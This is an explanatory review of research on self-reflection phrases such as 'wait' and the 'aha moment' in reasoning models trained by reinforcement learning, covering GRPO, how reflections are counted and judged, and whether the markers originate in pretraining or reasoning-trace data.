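# Self-reflection language and "aha moments" in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

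## What is an "aha moment", and when is a reflection superficial?

Reasoning models are large language models that write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. These steps often include phrases such as "wait", "let me double-check" and "that can't be right". In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published one such passage from a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero and named it an "aha moment". DeepSeek took it as a sign that a model can learn to reflect when training rewards little besides correct answers. Researchers have argued ever since about where these phrases come from and whether they affect the answer.

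### The training behind R1-Zero

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text but has no strong tendency to answer questions. Developers usually fine-tune it on worked examples before using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, and the training process adjusts the model's weights based on each attempt's score.

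DeepSeek skipped the middle step and applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025), an approach that researchers now call zero-RL. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version published in Nature that September, gives the fuller account. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy (whether the final answer matched the known answer, or the program passed its tests) and format (whether the model put its working between the required tags). It did not score the content of the working, which is why this kind of training is called outcome-rewarded RL. DeepSeek prompted the model to reason before answering and deliberately gave it no instruction to reflect.

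The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of G responses, and each response i gets a reward r_i. GRPO then converts the rewards into "advantages":

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model gives four answers to one question, one right and three wrong. Ignoring the format reward, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43, about −0.58. Training makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If three of the four were right, each right answer would get only +0.58 and the wrong one would get −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every numerator is zero and the group provides no training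 signal about correctness.

In general, if a share p of the group is right, a right answer gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)). DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question, so a single success among 15 failures would get about +3.87. A rare success on a hard question can therefore change the model strongly. GRPO limits this effect by clipping how much an update can gain from changing a response's probability, and by penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model.

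What matters most for the phrases is where the advantage lands. As Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, spell out, GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. A "wait" inside a right answer gets the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem, even if nothing came of the "wait". A sensible check inside an answer that later goes wrong gets −0.58 along with everything else. (Liu and colleagues also found that GRPO has a bias over response length, which is a separate matter.)

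The older algorithm, PPO, is meant to do better by training a second model to predict, from a half-finished response, how much reward is still to come. DeepSeek argued in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) that this prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote first. Reflection was therefore one reason DeepSeek used an algorithm that cannot distinguish useful reflections from useless ones.

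### What DeepSeek reported

Training raised the score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, from 15.6% for the base model to 71.0% for R1-Zero in the January report and 77.9% in the Nature version. Over the same run, responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, with no reward for length. *DeepSeek-R1* describes reflection, meaning revisiting and re-evaluating earlier steps, as arising "spontaneously" as responses grew longer.

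The famous passage comes from an intermediate version of the model. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. The model squares both sides twice and arrives at x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. After an ellipsis, it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then proposes to re-evaluate step by step. The printed excerpt ends after the model writes down the original equation and squares both sides again.

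The excerpt is an odd example of self-correction, because the algebra before the "wait" is right and the fresh start repeats the same first move. There was still a possible error to catch, since squaring adds false solutions. The four roots of the quartic add up to zero, while the original equation has just one solution, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. A model that summed the quartic's roots would wrongly answer 0. The second pass may have avoided that error, but DeepSeek printed neither the text that the ellipsis replaces nor the final answer. The excerpt therefore shows that the model wrote the words and started over, but not whether starting over helped.

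DeepSeek read much more into the passage, saying in the January report that it showed the model learning "to allocate more thinking time to a problem by reevaluating its initial approach". The researchers called it an aha moment for themselves too, because it displayed the "power and beauty of reinforcement learning". They meant that a model given the right incentives develops problem-solving strategies that nobody taught it.

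By September the claim had changed. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions after comments from peer reviewers. Guo and colleagues kept the passage on the aha moment, including the words "power and beauty", but they now characterise the moment by a sudden increase in the word "wait" during reflections. It is therefore a statistical change over a training run, rather than an episode in a single response as it was in January. Their conclusion is also more careful about where reflection comes from. They write that it "seemed to emerge organically" and that pretrained models already hold much of the potential that training brings out.

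The supplement gives the evidence for the sudden increase. Three experts each listed words that suggest reflection, then merged their lists into one of ten words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" followed a different pattern from the others. It was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

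Longer responses have more room for every word, including "wait", which could also explain these numbers. The sevenfold figure is a count, and responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands over the same period, so the rate per thousand tokens may have risen far less, or not at all. The late spike may also reflect length, since DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and Guo and colleagues credit that change with a jump in both length and accuracy. DeepSeek does not separate the two explanations. The words were also not new to the model family, since Liu and colleagues got "Aha" and "wait" from DeepSeek-V3-Base before any reinforcement learning.

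### The word, the behaviour and the function

Much of the later disagreement comes from using one name for three things. The first is a word, a reflection marker such as "wait" or "recheck", which signals that the model is reconsidering. The second is a behaviour, reflection proper, in which the model actually goes back over an earlier step in its text and tests, questions or revises it. The third is the function people hope reflection serves, which is to fix errors. DeepSeek's supplement counts words and its prose describes a behaviour, but fixing errors is what would make that behaviour worth having.

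They come apart easily. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24, which makes 408, and writes three responses:

- "17 × 24 = 398. Wait, let me double-check. Yes, 398."
- "17 × 24 = 408. Wait, let me double-check. 408 ÷ 24 = 17, so that holds."
- "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, so 398. No: 4 × 7 is 28, so 17 × 4 = 68, and the total is 408."

The first has a reflection word but no checking, and the error survives. The second has a reflection word and a real check, by division, but there was no error to fix. Only the third corrects a mistake, and it never uses "wait" or "double-check". It contains none of DeepSeek's ten words, so the supplement's method would score it zero.

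If the three responses form a GRPO group, their rewards of 0, 1 and 1 give advantages of −1.41, +0.71 and +0.71. Training then reinforces a check that found nothing as strongly as a correction that fixed the answer. The first response makes the phrase "Wait, let me double-check" less likely and the second makes it more likely, for reasons that have little to do with the phrase.

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that "reflection" can mean checking a result, finding the cause of an error, considering alternatives, or changing strategy. They label these separately when they annotate chains of thought. In one of their better examples, DeepSeek-R1 notices that a region inside a triangle supposedly has area 288 while the whole triangle has area 81. The model traces the contradiction to coordinates that were only there for drawing the figure,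 and starts again without them. A keyword count might not distinguish this from a brief confirmation like "Yes, 398".

### Four patterns in a base model

The word "superficial" entered the debate within three weeks of DeepSeek's report. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, gave mathematics questions to several base models with no reinforcement learning at all and found passages of self-reflection in most of the families they tried. They then read through responses from one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to see what the reflections did. They describe four patterns:

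1. The model double-checks a right answer and confirms it.
2. The model corrects a thought that was wrong.
3. The model spoils an answer that was right. In their example it has x = 12, reflects, and ends up with x = 4.
4. The model reflects over and over and never produces a valid answer, right or wrong.

These case studies show that all four things happen in a base model, but not how often each one does. Liu and colleagues deliberately left "wait" off their keyword list because it does not necessarily signal reflection and might be a hallucination. Seven months later, DeepSeek treated the same word as the defining mark of the aha moment.

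Liu and colleagues define superficial self-reflection as reflection that does not lead to an improved solution, but they apply the label only to patterns 3 and 4, which end in failure. Taken strictly, the definition also covers pattern 1, because the answer is already right before the check. They seem to have judged that confirming a right answer is a legitimate use of a check, as most people would if a careful student did it.

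Later papers use different criteria. Chen and colleagues call double-checks that come after an answer "largely superficial" because they mostly repeat the earlier reasoning, add little new information and rarely lead to a real revision. By that standard, many cases of pattern 1 would be superficial. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses more neutral terms. It defines a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next, where a candidate answer is any place in the chain of thought where the model states an answer to the question. A reflection is confirmatory if the answer stays the same and corrective if a wrong answer becomes a right one.

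| Answer before → after the reflection | Liu and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| right → right | pattern 1, not superficial | confirmatory |
| wrong → right | pattern 2, not superficial | corrective |
| right → wrong | pattern 3, superficial | neither term |
| wrong → same wrong answer | no pattern | confirmatory |
| wrong → different wrong answer | no pattern | neither term |
| repetition, no valid answer | pattern 4, superficial | no label unless two candidate answers appear |

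In the fourth row, a model states a wrong answer, announces a check and repeats the wrong answer. This fits none of the four patterns, yet it is what many people would picture on hearing "superficial reflection". The definition based on candidate answers misses any rethinking that happens before the first answer appears. DeepSeek's aha passage, as printed, has no candidate answer before the "wait", so by this definition it contains no reflection.

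When the answer does not change, none of these outcome labels distinguishes a good check from an empty one. Both are confirmatory under Kang and colleagues' scheme, even though dividing 408 by 24 would have exposed a wrong product and writing "Yes, 398" could not have exposed any error. To separate them, someone has to read the check itself or test whether the model's answer depends on it.

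## How are reflections counted, and how reliable are the counts?

Researchers automate the count because a million responses are too many to read. They search the text for certain words, use another language model to label the function of the text, or extract each answer the reasoning model states and see whether it changes. On the same responses, these methods can give different results for how fast reflection grows during training, and even for whether it grows or shrinks.

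### Word lists

A keyword count is easy to run, and anyone can repeat it exactly, but researchers disagree on which words to count. DeepSeek's ten include "but" and "however". *The First Impression Problem* (2025), a study of overthinking in reasoning models, uses only two English words, "Wait" and "But". d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, search for a much longer list of phrases, from "hold on" to "I stand corrected", but do not accept "but" or "however" alone as evidence.

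The choice of word list changes the result. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) used published lists to count words in the same outputs from OLMo-3 7B, an open model for which the Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints from throughout training. Over a zero-RL run, the words on DeepSeek's list became 1.9 times as frequent, "wait" alone about 2.5 times, and the seven words on the SimpleRL-Zoo project's list 5.6 times. In another version of the model, fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, the frequency of DeepSeek's words hardly changed, while that of the SimpleRL-Zoo words rose by about 30%.

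Keyword lists also count words that aren't used to reflect. Kou and colleagues had experts judge 27 uses of "wait" that OLMo-3 wrote during its main pretraining stage, and 27 from after mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data. The experts judged 2 of the first group and 15 of the second to be reflective. After reinforcement learning, the model also writes sentences like "Wait, 2 is 2/1," which only restates a value that was already right.

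Lists also miss unannounced corrections such as "No: 4 × 7 is 28", and they can't show how common those corrections are.

### Language models as judges

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, measured reflection both ways while applying zero-RL to ten base models. Their seven keywords were "recheck", "rethink", "try again", "wait", "alternatively", "retry" and "however". For the second measure they gave responses to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to pick out four behaviours:

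- **Backtracking:** the model identifies an error and explicitly changes its approach.
- **Verification:** it systematically checks intermediate results.
- **Subgoal setting:** it breaks the problem into smaller steps.
- **Enumeration:** it works through all the possible cases.

Only backtracking and verification are kinds of reflection. The other two are ways of solving a problem the first time round.

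In DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses, keywords stayed rare and their frequency barely changed over training, while the behaviours that GPT-4o identified became substantially more frequent. Zeng and colleagues read labelled responses, found that many of the behaviours appeared without a keyword, and concluded that keywords correlate only weakly with reflection.

Results for another of their models, Mistral-Small-24B, support the same conclusion. Verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% of responses to about 50% on a set of olympiad problems, according to GPT-4o's labels. Kou and colleagues later sampled the same trained model on an easier test, MATH-500, and found "wait" seven times in 1.5 million tokens, some of them in garbled text. If the labels are even roughly right, the model often checks its work but almost never writes "wait", the word DeepSeek treated as the mark of the aha moment.

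The printed examples from DeepSeek-Math-7B are less convincing than the graphs. In one, the model has to find a number *a* from some averages of multiples of 3 and 4. It correctly derives *a* = 27, then writes 12 where it needs 48, and ends up with a list of integers in which one average is 23 instead of the required 42. It flags the mismatch, writes "Let's try again", averages a different pair of numbers to get 27, and gives that as *a*. Zeng and colleagues offer this as verification and backtracking without a keyword, but "try again" is on their keyword list. The retry also does not identify the error, and it returns the same answer the model had already derived.

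In a second example, they credit the model with implicit verification because, they say, it recalculates a dot product and the lengths of two vectors. But the solution they print calculates each of these only once, as a step needed to find the angle the question asks for.

The keywords probably undercount reflections, and GPT-4o probably overcounts them. Zeng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors", which can only have raised the counts. Longer responses may also explain some of the increase, since DeepSeek-Math-7B's grew from around 300 tokens to more than 1,200. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also used GPT-4o, but they told it, "Be conservative; these events are rare."

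### A judge that reversed the trend

Kou and colleagues tested how closely automated judges matched people in identifying revisions, meaning sentences that change an earlier value, negate an earlier statement or restart a derivation. Revision is a narrower category than reflection, which also includes checks that confirm a result.

The sample was 60 sentences, some with markers and some without, taken from OLMo-3's base model and from late in its zero-RL run. Ten annotators with PhD-level training discussed the sentences, without seeing any suggested answer, until they agreed on one label for each. Two language models labelled the same sentences.

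| Who labelled | Revisions, base model | Revisions, late in training | Agreement with experts (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1.3% | 15.9% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% | 0.71 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. The correction matters when a category is rare. If two raters each label a random 5% of sentences as revisions, they will agree on 90.5% of sentences (0.95² + 0.05²). Raters who each label 5% of sentences as revisions and agree on 95% of all sentences therefore get a κ of only 0.47.

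All three labellers give similar figures for the late checkpoint. Qwen's counts fall rather than rise only because it found twenty times as many revisions in the base model as the experts did. Its κ of 0.64 does not show this concentration of false positives, since κ pools all the sentences and does not depend on which checkpoint the mistakes fall in. A few mistakes spread evenly across the checkpoints would not have changed the trend.

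On a much larger sample of OLMo-3's sentences, Qwen's revision labels fell from 18.0 to 13.8 per hundred. A researcher with only Qwen as a judge could easily have reported that reinforcement learning makes models revise less. Kou and colleagues moved the Qwen result out of their main text, following a rule they had set before the audit. A simple rule-based detector did worse than either model, with a κ of 0.3.

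Sixty sentences are too few to say how much revision actually rose. The 95% interval around the experts' 15.9% runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. The percentages are also weighted to make up for the deliberate mix of sentences, so a handful of heavily weighted ones can move them a long way. (One unweighted sentence in 60 would already be 1.7%, more than the experts' whole figure for the base model.)

The agreement figures also vary between audits. In an earlier audit of 59 sentences, κ was 0.19 for Qwen and 0.63 for gpt-oss-20b. These values were low partly because revisions were rare in that sample, and a statistic less affected by rarity gave 0.79 and 0.92. In a separate audit of 40 passages that followed an inserted word, gpt-oss-20b's κ was only 0.43, so it is not a reliable judge for every task. Because the annotators settled their labels by discussion, it is unknown how often they would have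 agreed working alone.

The audit still shows that a judge can agree reasonably well with human labels yet get the direction of a trend wrong. Anyone who uses a judge to compare checkpoints therefore needs human labels from each checkpoint.

### Extracting the answers

Kang and colleagues define a reflection by the candidate answers on either side of it, so they do not have to judge whether a passage reflects. A language model marks every line that states a candidate answer, and a program compares each candidate with the known answer. The language model only has to recognise which quantity the problem requires, which is much easier than solving the problem or assessing a check.

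Human readers checked 100 responses and accepted 94% of the 426 candidates the extractor had found. Kang and colleagues also tried two extractor models with two prompts each, and the first candidate appeared in about the same part of the response in all four combinations.

The 94% figure covers only the answers the extractor found. If the extractor misses the first answer, the reflection that follows is counted as part of the reasoning before it. Any check the model makes before its first answer also goes uncounted. Restatements can inflate the count. If a model writes "so x = 12" and, on the next line, "the answer is therefore 12", and the extractor marks both, the definition counts a confirmatory reflection even though the model checked nothing.

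*The First Impression Problem* uses a simpler rule. It splits the response into chunks and treats the earliest chunk containing the final answer as the point where the model first reached that answer. This needs no second model, but it cannot detect when the model first stated a different answer and later abandoned it, which is the most important case for a study of self-correction.

### How definitions drive the numbers

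d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro count a response only if it contains both an explicit cue and a material revision of the plan, and treat doubtful cases as negative. By that standard, 6.31% of their responses contain a shift. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, split responses into steps at the line breaks and asked GPT-5 whether each step monitors, evaluates or revises the model's own reasoning, and about a third of all steps did.

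These figures have different denominators. A response that contains "let me check that" thirty times but never changes course adds thirty steps to Long and colleagues' count and nothing to d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's. Long and colleagues also studied models built to reason at length, whereas most of d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's responses came from a small Qwen model that they had trained with a limit of at most 750 tokens.

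To see the effect of the definitions alone, take the three answers to 17 × 24 again and apply each rule to the same text:

| Rule | "398. Wait… Yes, 398." | "408. Wait… 408 ÷ 24 = 17" | "398. No:… 408." |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's ten words | counts | counts | does not count |
| Long and colleagues: reflective step | counts | counts | borderline |
| Kou and colleagues: revision | does not count | does not count | counts |
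| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro: shift | does not count | does not count | does not count |
| Kang and colleagues: reflection | confirmatory | confirmatory | corrective |

The third answer is borderline for Long and colleagues because they require language about the model's own reasoning, such as "I should check", and treat plain calculation as problem solving rather than reflection. Their labels therefore still depend partly on markers, which using a language model was supposed to avoid. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro exclude the same answer because they require a change of strategy. They tell human annotators not to count small arithmetic fixes, even those that make a wrong answer right.

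They also cut each chain of thought to 4,096 characters, roughly a thousand tokens, before GPT-4o reads it. This hardly matters for their own small models but could hide most of a long response from DeepSeek-R1. Some of their figures are also hard to reconcile. For R1 on MATH-500, they report a shift rate of 0.00–0.25% in the main text but 4.70–5.17% in the results table. For the small Qwen model on the same problems, the full detector finds shifts in 2.2% of responses, while a looser version that needs only a cue finds at most 1.2%. The full detector should find fewer, since it adds a condition. This may be because GPT-4o could also accept cues missing from the list.

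People find these judgments hard as well. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked volunteers to label 20 responses, the average κ between two volunteers was only 0.42. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 18 of the responses (κ = 0.79), but the volunteers disagreed so much that their majority vote is an unreliable standard for evaluating a judge, and the sample is very small.

Long and colleagues had a human expert label 1,000 steps, and the labels matched GPT-5's on 88.7% of them (κ = 0.81). Most of the mismatches were steps that GPT-5 left unclassified. This is the largest comparison with human labels, but it covered only steps that GPT-5 had already labelled reflective. The expert only sorted them into changes of strategy, checks that found an error and checks that did not, so no human checked the figure of one third.

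## Do the markers come from reinforcement learning or from earlier training?

DeepSeek counted several times more reflection words by the end of R1-Zero's training than at the start. That count covers only reinforcement learning, so researchers have to test base models, and ideally follow them through pretraining, to find out whether the habit was already there. Most of the base models they have tested reflect at least occasionally. In the open models that researchers can trace, however, the word "wait" nearly always came from training data that contained reasoning text.

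### Base models before reinforcement learning

In February 2025, Liu and colleagues gave 500 questions from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, to base models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Math, Rho-Math and Llama families. Each model answered every question eight times at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, for a total of 40,000 responses per model. (Temperature sets how random the choice of each token is. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most likely token.) A base model may continue a question instead of answering it, so they tried two prompt templates on each model and kept the one it followed better.

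Liu and colleagues found the most reflection in the Qwen2.5 models' responses, which included phrases such as "recheck", "rethink" and "try again". Responses from Microsoft's Rho-Math included "re-evaluate" and "check again", and those from DeepSeek-Math-7B included "let's think again". They found no reflection keywords in Llama-3.1-8B's responses. Reflection tended to be more common at higher temperatures. Liu and colleagues suspect that the phrases each model family uses most come from its pretraining data.

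Most open replications of R1-Zero started from Qwen2.5, so many of the researchers who saw reflection emerge during reinforcement learning had started with the models most inclined to it. One early replication, SimpleRL-Zero, published an example of its trained model reflecting on a question. Liu and colleagues gave the same question to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had no reinforcement learning, and it already corrected itself.

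Qwen2.5 is an unusual base model, though. In their March 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 models answered every question even without a template. Qwen's developers pretrained the mathematics versions partly on data from a chat model, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the models learned from text that joined questions with their answers. If so, these models had already been through something close to fine-tuning, and their reflections could come from that training.

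DeepSeek-V3-Base is a better test, and it is also the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Of the six models in the March paper, it answered least often without a template, as expected of a model that has only learned to continue text. Liu and colleagues ran it on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's template and found "a decent amount" of self-reflection. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, it writes "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gives a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. The "\*awkward silence\*" looks like something picked up from a web forum. In another response, it finds no valid solution to an equation and decides to check the problem's conditions again. In a trigonometry problem, it writes "Aha!" to introduce a new idea rather than a correction.

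They counted a response as self-reflection only when a keyword search and GPT-4o-mini both flagged it, because each made mistakes alone. The keyword search flagged a response that only described a procedure ("increase k and check again"). GPT-4o-mini flagged an ordinary search, in which the response stepped down from 496 to 492 while looking for a multiple of both 3 and 4.

The March paper also weakens the February result for Llama. It reports that Llama models frequently write "think again", a phrase the February test had counted as reflective in DeepSeek-Math. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference. It is safer to conclude that Llama base models reflect less often than Qwen2.5 than that they never reflect.

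### Planted errors during pretraining

A finished base model shows that reflection came before reinforcement learning, but not when it appeared. Essential AI, a company in San Francisco, followed it through pretraining in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). The researchers used 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, the predecessor of OLMo-3, in sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Base models seldom reflect unprompted, so they built problems that a model could solve only by overcoming a mistake:

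1. They took a question with a correct chain of thought, either from an existing dataset or written by a stronger model.
2. They introduced small errors, usually with the help of a stronger model, so that the reasoning led to a wrong answer.
3. They added "Wait," at the end.
4. The checkpoint continued the text, and they looked at whether it reached the right answer.

They call success on these problems situational reflection, because the mistake is someone else's. To test self-reflection, they replaced the planted attempts with the checkpoint's own failed ones and kept only questions that every checkpoint of that size had got wrong.

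The checkpoints were tested on six sets of problems covering mathematics, code, logic and trivia, which gave 240 pairs of a checkpoint and a problem set. In 231 of them the checkpoint overcame at least one planted error, and in 154 it overcame at least one of its own. One success is weak evidence when the largest set has 9,070 problems, so the trends are more informative. Accuracy on planted errors rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76 across the six sets, but for the models' own errors the average was only 0.36. The rate at which checkpoints remarked on their own errors rose more reliably, with an average correlation of 0.72. Pretraining therefore seems to have increased how often checkpoints remarked on their own errors more steadily than how often they corrected them, although the self-reflection questions were very hard by design.

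Some of these markers appear early in pretraining. A checkpoint of a 7B model, trained on 198 billion of the model's 4 trillion tokens (about 5%), continued one problem with "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

In that example the researchers supplied the "Wait,". To find out how much the word contributed, they ran one set, of grade-school word problems, with no trigger and with the much blunter "Wait, I made a mistake". With no trigger, later checkpoints still solved more problems than earlier ones, mostly without mentioning an error. With the plain "Wait,", accuracy closely followed a weighted average:

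accuracy with "Wait," = e × (accuracy with "Wait, I made a mistake") + (1 − e) × (accuracy from unannounced recoveries with no trigger)

Here e is the share of responses in which the checkpoint explicitly acknowledged an error after "Wait,". Suppose a checkpoint does so 40% of the time, solves 50% of problems when told of a mistake, and solves 10% with no trigger. The formula then gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%. In other words, "Wait," helped about as much as being told of a mistake when the checkpoint acknowledged an error, and hardly at all otherwise. The researchers treat this as a causal link between explicit reflection and accuracy, but the evidence is weaker than that because they did not control which problems drew an acknowledgement.

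The category "implicit reflection" is also broad. It includes every right answer without a remark about the error, so a checkpoint that ignored the planted reasoning and solved the problem from scratch would qualify. The explicit remarks are better evidence. DeepSeek-V3 identified them. On three problem sets that people had also labelled, at least 95% of the responses it flagged were real cases, but it missed between 24% and 39% of the cases people found, so the true rates are probably higher than reported.

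This experiment can show whether a model makes good use of "Wait,", but not whether the model would write it on its own. OLMo-2 could continue sensibly from the word, but Kou and colleagues later found that the finished OLMo-2 7B base model wrote "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens.

### Borrowed reasoning and hidden states

In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured spontaneous and prompted reflection in pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 test problems, about 0.6% of the model's responses contained a reflection keyword. They compared it with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text from its reasoning model R1. Almost all of that model's responses contained a keyword, and "wait" accounted for about 97% of the reflections detected.

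Reflection is rare in a small general-purpose Qwen model, at 0.6% of responses, but this does not conflict with the higher figures from Liu and colleagues' tests. Their March paper counts a question if any of its eight responses contains reflection. If each response had an independent 0.6% chance, about 4.7% of questions would count (1 − 0.994⁸), or 23 out of 500. The models and keyword lists also differ.

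Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the pretrained model rarely reflected because it could not, or because its own reasoning seldom led to a point where it would. They took the fine-tuned model's chain of thought up to just before a "wait" and had the pretrained model continue it. The pretrained model reflected in 18.6% of cases, about 30 times its usual rate.

They conclude that the ability is latent in the pretrained model. The result does show that the model can write a reflection where another model would, but a base model continues text in the style it is given, and the borrowed text comes from a model that writes "wait" constantly. Some of the increase may therefore be imitation. A useful control would be to give the pretrained model the same kind of text, cut at points where the fine-tuned model carried on without reflecting. If the pretrained model reflected just as often there,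 the 18.6% would mostly measure imitation of style.

Zhu and colleagues also examined both models' hidden states, the long lists of numbers that represent each token and change from layer to layer. They collected the hidden states of tokens just before a reflection, often a full stop, and compared them with those of the same tokens in places where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. In a two-dimensional projection, the two groups overlap in the early layers and separate in the later ones. This happens in the pretrained model too, when it processes the borrowed reasoning.

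So the pretrained model represents some difference between full stops before "wait" and other full stops. The ones before "wait" may more often follow a contradiction or a finished calculation, and a model could represent that difference without any intention to reflect or tendency to check its work.

A further experiment gives this difference some causal weight. For a given layer, they subtracted the average hidden state of the non-reflective group from that of the reflective group. This gives a direction v, which they used to alter the model's hidden state h as it wrote:

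new h = h + α v ⟨h, v⟩

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h already points along v, and a positive α strengthens that component. Strengthening it in pretrained Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 44.8% to 56.8% and roughly doubled response length. Forcing the model to continue by appending "wait" made responses longer still but raised accuracy only to 46.0%, so the extra length alone does not explain the gain. In the fine-tuned 1.5B model, v also differs substantially from the model's representation of the word "wait".

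Pretraining evidently left a direction in Qwen2.5 that researchers could use to improve its answers. It is harder to say whether that direction is specific to reflection, because the main results report the accuracy and length of the steered responses, not how often they contained reflection.

### Where "wait" enters the models

Kou and colleagues studied the question by measuring how often 120 released or final models wrote "wait" in their answers, mainly to MATH-500. They treated the word as nearly absent if a model used it fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens (once per 20,000). They compared training routes for 54 of the models. The rest include ordinary chat models and models whose training is undisclosed.

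| Starting model and training | Median uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens | Models that write it |
|---|---|---|
| Base lacks "wait", then zero-RL | 0 | 1 of 18 |
| Base lacks "wait", then fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 3.54 | 13 of 14 |
| Base already has "wait", then further training | 3.77 | 9 of 9 |
| Trained model already has "wait", then RL | 4.23 | 9 of 9 |
| Developers kept the base private | 4.24 | 4 of 4 |

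(A reasoning trace is a chain of thought that some other model has written, which developers use as a training example.)

In the 17 zero-RL runs where "wait" stayed nearly absent, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points. The clearest comparison is between two models trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained by zero-RL, solves 91.4% of the problems, and "wait" appeared four times in 2.4 million tokens of its output. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, fine-tuned on traces from R1, solves 89.5%, and "wait" appears in its output about once every 300 tokens, a rate well over a thousand times higher.

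The median gain overstates how much mathematics these models learned. Open-Reasoner-Zero's base model scores 10.8% with that project's prompt template and 50.4% with another. Kou and colleagues' own run raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 16.9% to 76.0%, but Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from the same base model with no template. Part of each gain therefore comes from overcoming an unsuitable prompt. The point about the word still holds, because the trained models solve most of the problems without using it.

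The 18 runs are also not fully independent, since fourteen start from Qwen2.5 models, three from Qwen3, and only one from another family, Mistral. Kou and colleagues also had runs from Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, but excluded them because they could not reproduce the published accuracy. Neither model wrote "wait" after training.

The exception is a model from the General-Reasoner project, trained by zero-RL from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. The trained model writes it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to begin real corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." When Kou and colleagues changed the sampling settings, the rate stayed between 0.14 and 0.37. But the same training recipe produced a rate of only 0.04 in the larger Qwen3-14B-Base. When Kou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with their own recipe, the rate briefly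 reached 0.08 and ended at 0.03.

They hypothesize that the word was latent in this base model because one stage of Qwen3's pretraining increased the share of reasoning and synthetic data. It is unclear whether that data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning can reward "wait" only if the model sometimes writes it, but even rare use can be enough, because a long run samples so much text that a word found once in 400,000 tokens will turn up many times.

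The OLMo-3 7B checkpoints show most clearly when a model starts using a reflection word. "Wait" stayed at or below 0.04 per 1,000 tokens throughout the main pretraining stage, then rose to 4.03 after mid-training and 4.94 in the final base model, all before any reinforcement learning. The developers had added thinking traces to the mid-training data to prepare the model for zero-RL. Other recent base models whose pretraining included reasoning data also use "wait", such as Xiaomi's MiMo-7B (4.95) and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B (4.18).

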